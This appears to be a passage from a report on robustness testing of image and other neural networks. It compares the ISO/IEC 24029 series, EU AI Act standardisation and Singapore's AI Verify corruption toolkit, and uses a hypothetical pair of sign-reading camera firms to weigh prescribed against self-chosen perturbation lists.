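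A firmer conclusion would be possible if the listed families were a random sample. If a tester drew 15 families at random from all those a system might meet, and the network passed on every one, the tester could say with 95% confidence that it would fail on at most 18% of all families, since $1-0.05^{1/15}\approx 0.18$. If the 15 overlapped so much that they counted as only six independent draws, the limit would rise to 39%. Both limits ignore how often each family occurs, so the failures could still include the most common one.

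The calculation doesn't apply to real benchmarks, because there is no complete collection of families to draw from. Testers choose families by hand, which favours changes that are easy to program.

The overlap score, the minimal sample distance and the six categories compare only changes that somebody has already programmed, so they cannot be used to identify possible faults in a camera that has not been built yet.

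## What standards and assessment catalogues require

Since no list of perturbations can be complete, a standard can either prescribe an incomplete list or regulate how each firm draws up its own. International standards leave the list to the firm, while some official toolkits include a fixed one. This choice largely determines whether a buyer or regulator can compare the robustness results of two similar products.

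### The ISO/IEC draft on statistical tests

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write joint standards on the robustness of neural networks under the number 24029. Part 3 covers statistical methods, which measure a network's performance on samples of data, as nearly all perturbation tests do. In June 2026, the ISO/IEC project page still listed Part 3 as a Draft International Standard (ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3; ISO/IEC, 2025). National standards bodies had finished voting on the draft on 28 April 2026, but the final text may differ.

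Under the draft, a firm assesses its network roughly as follows:

1. It defines the domain of use. For a program that transcribes German as spoken in Germany, background voices and cheap microphones are inside the domain and Austrian German is outside. The firm states whether it is testing inside or outside the domain.
2. It specifies the perturbations by type, variability and intensity, and justifies them. At first it works top-down, splitting the domain into parts such as weather, lighting and road conditions and deriving perturbations from each, much as in a hazard analysis. Later it works bottom-up, adding perturbations found in real data, such as records of failures.
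3. If the test method needs it, the firm states how the network should respond. The output may have to stay the same, for example, or change only within a given limit.
4. It sets a threshold for each test in advance and justifies it. If it can't do this at the start, it sets the threshold during development, from a baseline measurement.
5. It collects or generates the test data, and documents the selection criteria and every tool or algorithm that altered the data.
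6. It tests each perturbation separately whenever possible, then tests meaningful combinations.
7. After release, it regularly collects data from actual use and checks the network against the same thresholds, more often if the risk is high.

Firms often store a network's internal numbers at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The draft recommends checking whether this pushes the network past its thresholds.

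In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The firm must document the domain, the thresholds and the origin of the data, and it must test perturbations separately and in combination. Describing the type, variability and intensity of the perturbations is only recommended, as is working top-down at the start. A firm could therefore comply without writing down a severity scale, although its records of the tools it used would probably show the settings. The draft does not require the firm to publish its documentation, so a buyer may see only the final verdict.

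### What the draft leaves open

The draft doesn't list perturbation families that every firm must test, and it sets no severity scale or pass mark. Its examples range from power line noise in heart recordings to accents in speech. ISO/IEC explain that nobody can list every way of specifying the circumstances of a test, because these depend largely on what the system is used for. That is reasonable for a document meant to cover images, text, sound and sensor readings. The draft also doesn't define a "meaningful" combination or ask for a covering array, so a firm could comply by testing one plausible pair.

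The rule for passing one kind of test also favours weak networks, which have less accuracy to lose. The firm compares performance under expected and unexpected conditions and counts the network as robust if the difference is below the threshold. With a threshold of 36 percentage points, AlexNet would pass on ImageNet-C and ResNet-50 would fail, although ResNet-50 makes far fewer errors. A firm can prevent this by also setting a minimum accuracy under perturbation, but the rule doesn't require one.

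For another kind of test, the firm calculates the share of test instances that fail. The draft doesn't specify whether an instance is one altered picture or an original together with all its altered versions, so a firm can report either an average or a worst-of-k score.

The rule also doesn't account for chance, because it uses the measured drop. Suppose a network's true drop is 11 percentage points and the limit is 10. If the perturbation changes 12% of the answers from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, the network would pass about 30% of the time with 200 test pictures, but only about 0.2% of the time with 10,000. The draft sets no minimum number of pictures for this test, so a network slightly over the limit is more likely to pass if the test set is small.

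### The two earlier parts

Part 1, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (ISO/IEC, 2021), is a technical report that gives background on the available methods and sets no requirements. Its workflow runs from stating goals through planning and conducting tests to a decision. The workflow includes a statistical test of whether the network is robust enough, which would reduce the problem with small samples. The report describes evaluation as case-specific because organisations need different goals and metrics.

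Part 2, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023), is a full standard on formal methods, which try to prove a property mathematically instead of testing samples. In one of its examples, the property is that the network still recognises a car in a photograph after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. The method returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. A proof covers every angle in that range, which a grid search cannot do, but only for that photograph. Someone still has to decide whether rotation matters and whether 5 degrees is enough. Part 3 complements Part 2 by sampling a wider variety of conditions without giving proofs. All three parts leave the choice of perturbations to the assessors.

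### Two firms with the same camera

Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, each sell a camera unit that reads road signs. They buy the same hardware and network, and the network reads 95% of unaltered sign pictures correctly. Both follow the steps in the draft.

| Step | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Domain of use | Day and night; the driver takes over in fog | Day and night, in any weather |
| Perturbation families | Noise, defocus blur, low light | Fog, a branch over the sign, motion blur |
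| Severity | Three mild levels | Five levels, up to half the sign hidden |
| Limit on accuracy lost | Less than 8 points | Less than 20 points |
| Accuracy lost to each family | 4, 6 and 2 points | 14, 18 and 13 points |
| Combination tested | Noise in low light, 7 points lost | Fog with motion blur, 19 points lost |
| Verdict | Robust | Robust |

Alder justifies its limit by the performance of its previous model, and Birch by how often drivers misread such signs. The draft allows both, since it calls for firms to base thresholds on the task, the context and existing knowledge. Alder can also hand control to the driver in fog, because the draft allows organisational measures to achieve robustness.

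Both cameras use the same network, but a buyer who compares the reports will see an average loss of 4 points for Alder and 15 for Birch, and may conclude that Alder's camera is much better. Alder's limit also looks stricter. On Birch's tests, Alder's camera would lose 13 to 18 points and exceed Alder's own limit every time, while Birch's camera would easily pass Alder's tests.

An auditor could object that Alder left out branches, which can block signs in any weather. The draft gives some basis for this objection because it requires tests to cover the domain of use "as much as possible", but it doesn't specify how much coverage is enough. Alder could answer that its camera films each sign in many frames and usually gets a clear view of it in some of them. The auditor would need evidence about the roads to judge that answer.

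Even if both firms had chosen noise, their results might differ, because the ImageNet-C code in yamle adds weaker noise to smaller pictures at the same level. If Birch adds noise to whole camera frames and Alder adds it to signs cut out at 64 pixels, Alder's "level 3" noise is only as strong as Birch's "level 2". The draft requires each firm to document its tools but doesn't list the details another laboratory would need to repeat the test, such as image size, random seeds and storage format.

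Publishing accuracy at every level would solve only part of the problem, because Alder and Birch have no perturbation family in common. If they exchanged their altered pictures and ran each other's tests, they would find within a day that their networks perform identically. Neither the draft nor ordinary competition gives them a reason to make that exchange.

### European law and the standard still to come

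Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) criticises the Act for underspecifying both what robustness means and how to assess it. The Act leaves such details to technical standards, which the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* lists robustness as item 7 of this request. A firm that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks that a standard's content reflects the law before citing it.

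The robustness standard is far from that point. The May 2025 version of *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, shows a plan for a single Part 2 on accuracy and robustness. DIN now lists accuracy as Part 4 and robustness as Part 5, with the planned number EN 18229-5. Both projects officially began on 4 August 2026. Part 2 now covers transparency, according to Luxembourg's July overview, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026).

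Other parts are further along. The part of CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on logging, or automatic record-keeping, went to national members for comment in May 2026. CEN and CENELEC (2025) had adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to speed up the AI Act standards, but a separate robustness project followed only ten months later. The committee may already have text for the restarted project, since it can reuse work from the joint plan.

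For now, no European standard for the Act specifies which perturbation families to test, how severe to make them or what loss to accept. The ISO/IEC series is the obvious substitute. The GuardAI Consortium's *Review of EU and international standards* (2026), from a European research project on AI in safety-critical devices, collected 886 standards and chose Parts 1 and 2 of the series to analyse in detail. The European committee responsible for the AI Act standards also worked with ISO/IEC on Part 2, so the European text may take a similar approach. However, following the series does not by itself bring the presumption of conformity.

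European draft standards also separate ordinary damage from deliberate attacks. DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), a separate draft from a different working group, covers inputs designed to make a model err. The ISO/IEC draft puts both under robustness. The European separation matches the difference between average and worst-case scores, but some perturbations could fall under either standard, such as a sticker on a road sign, which may be vandalism or an attack.

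Cars and aircraft already have safety rules for their software. Part 1 of the ISO/IEC series mentions ISO 26262, a road vehicle standard that requires specific actions to justify how engineers design, implement and test embedded software. ISO/IEC caution that methods for validating ordinary software do not always transfer to neural networks. A carmaker that already has to justify its tests would probably find Part 3's approach familiar, but two carmakers could still choose different tests.

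### Singapore's fixed list

AI Verify, a testing toolkit from Singapore, takes the opposite approach for image classifiers. AI Verify's *Image Corruption Toolbox* contains 19 corruption functions:

| Group | Functions |
|---|---|
| General | Gaussian noise, Poisson noise, salt and pepper noise |
| Blur | Defocus, Gaussian, glass, horizontal motion, vertical motion, zoom |
| Digital | Brightness up, brightness down, contrast up, contrast down, compression, random tilt, saturation |
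| Environmental | Rain, fog, snow |

Each function has five severity levels, so the toolkit makes 95 altered versions of each picture. The user supplies labelled pictures and can choose a seed that determines which examples the report displays, but the standard inputs don't include a choice of families or levels. The toolkit then plots accuracy against severity for each function, starting with the unaltered pictures.

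If Alder and Birch ran the toolkit on the same sign pictures, they should get almost the same curves. Small differences could remain because the toolkit needs ImageMagick, a separate image program whose version may vary. The firms could still choose which results to show. Each of the four AI Verify packages, including *Environment Corruptions* for rain, fog and snow, can run on its own, so a buyer would have to ask for all four.

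Most of the list is familiar from ImageNet-C, but it also contains rain, darkening and a random tilt, which are not among the 15 usual ImageNet-C types. It includes no obstructions, such as a branch. Nine of the 19 functions are noises or blurs, which Laugros and colleagues found to overlap heavily, so averaging all 19 would give noises and blurs nearly half of the weight. Reporting each function separately avoids this.

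AI Verify's *Robustness Toolbox* tests deliberate attacks with a boundary attack, which starts from an input that the model gets wrong and moves it gradually towards the original input while keeping the answer wrong. Like the European standards, the toolkit separates ordinary damage from attacks. Its developers designed the attack test mainly for images and advise caution with tabular data, on which they have not tested it thoroughly.

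The main differences come down to who makes each choice:

| Document or tool | Families | Severity levels | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 | The firm | The firm | The firm, before the test |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | The firm | The firm, as a range | The property must hold over the whole range |
| Article 15 of the AI Act | Open until a European standard settles it | Open | Open |
| AI Verify, image corruptions | The toolkit | The toolkit | The user |
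| ImageNet-C | The benchmark | The benchmark | None |

None of these standards and catalogues sets a numerical limit on how much accuracy a system may lose. A single figure would be hard to defend, since a loss of 10 percentage points may be acceptable for a program that sorts holiday photographs but not for one that reads speed limits.

### Prescribed lists: comparability against fit

The two-firm example is the main argument for a prescribed list. When both firms use the same families, levels and code, differences between their results come from the products and the test pictures. A prescribed list also takes the choice of tests away from the party with the most interest in the outcome. Alder could end up with mild tests without being dishonest, because engineers think first of the conditions they designed for, which the camera handles well. Small firms also save the cost of a hazard analysis,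 and an auditor can rerun the test without first judging whether it was sensible.

However, a prescribed list of perturbations can be a poor fit for a particular product. *Lost in Vagueness* argues that tests, metrics and thresholds have to suit a system's purpose and operating conditions, and that even small changes in those conditions can require very different evaluations. For example, fog and snow are irrelevant to chest X-rays, but if their scores are included in an average, good results on them can hide a bad result on a relevant perturbation family.

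Fixed functions may also imitate the damage too crudely. NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision*, the documentation of a toolkit for testing image systems, criticises standard image libraries because their rotation, scaling and noise ignore the physics of particular sensors. NRTK's developers offer their own physics-based perturbations as the remedy, so they have an interest in this argument. But it agrees with what Kar and colleagues found when they added depth to blur. The motion blur in Birch's camera, for instance, depends on exposure time and vehicle vibration, so one fixed set of levels can't represent every vehicle.

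Developers can also train for a public list by adding its 19 functions, or changes that closely resemble them, to their training images. Mintun and colleagues found that much of a good score can come from training on similar changes. If the list gave firms a presumption of conformity, they would have a strong reason to train for it and little reason to test anything else. Updating the list would help, but every update makes new results harder to compare with old ones.

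Firms that choose their own lists of perturbations can still train for the test. Alder can train its network on noise, blur and low light, and then test it on the same three. The ISO/IEC draft recommends that test data be as independent of the training data as practical, but it does not require the perturbation families to differ. The advantage of a firm's own list is that training on it at least prepares the network for the conditions in which people will use it.

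### Mixed designs

A mixed design combines a short prescribed core with families of perturbations that each firm derives from its own domain of use. Suppose an industry body required every maker of sign-reading cameras to test noise, motion blur and fog at stated strengths on a shared set of pictures. Alder and Birch would then report the same core results, and buyers would see that the cameras perform alike. Alder would have to run the fog test even though its drivers take over in fog. In the ISO/IEC draft's terms, this test would be outside Alder's domain, and it would show what happens if the camera doesn't notice the fog. Birch could add branches and Alder low light, each with its own justification. Reports would need to list the core scores separately, because only those would be comparable.

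The core would remain easy to train for. An assessor could make that harder by drawing some families at random from a larger pool, after the firm has finished training. Suppose the pool has 60 families, the network fails on 12 of them, and the assessor draws ten. The chance of missing all 12 is

$$\frac{\binom{48}{10}}{\binom{60}{10}}\approx 0.087$$

so the assessor finds at least one failing family about 91% of the time. With a fixed public list of ten, a firm could train until none of the ten failed and leave the other failures untouched. Random draws make two firms' results less comparable, because one firm may draw harder families than the other. The assessor can reduce this by drawing one set of families for all firms assessed in the same period and publishing it afterwards, so that others can check the results.

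Prescribing the severity scale would help even where firms choose their own perturbation families. If firms reported visibility in metres for every fog test, and the standard deviation and image size for every noise test, readers could compare any two tests in the same family. This would take little effort and is compatible with the current ISO/IEC draft, which already recommends describing intensity.

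Firms could also file their thresholds with an auditor before testing. The draft requires them to set thresholds in advance, but a document in a firm's own records doesn't show whether the firm set its threshold before or after seeing the result. Alder's 8 points and Birch's 20 would still differ, but a customer would know that neither firm had changed its threshold to fit the result.
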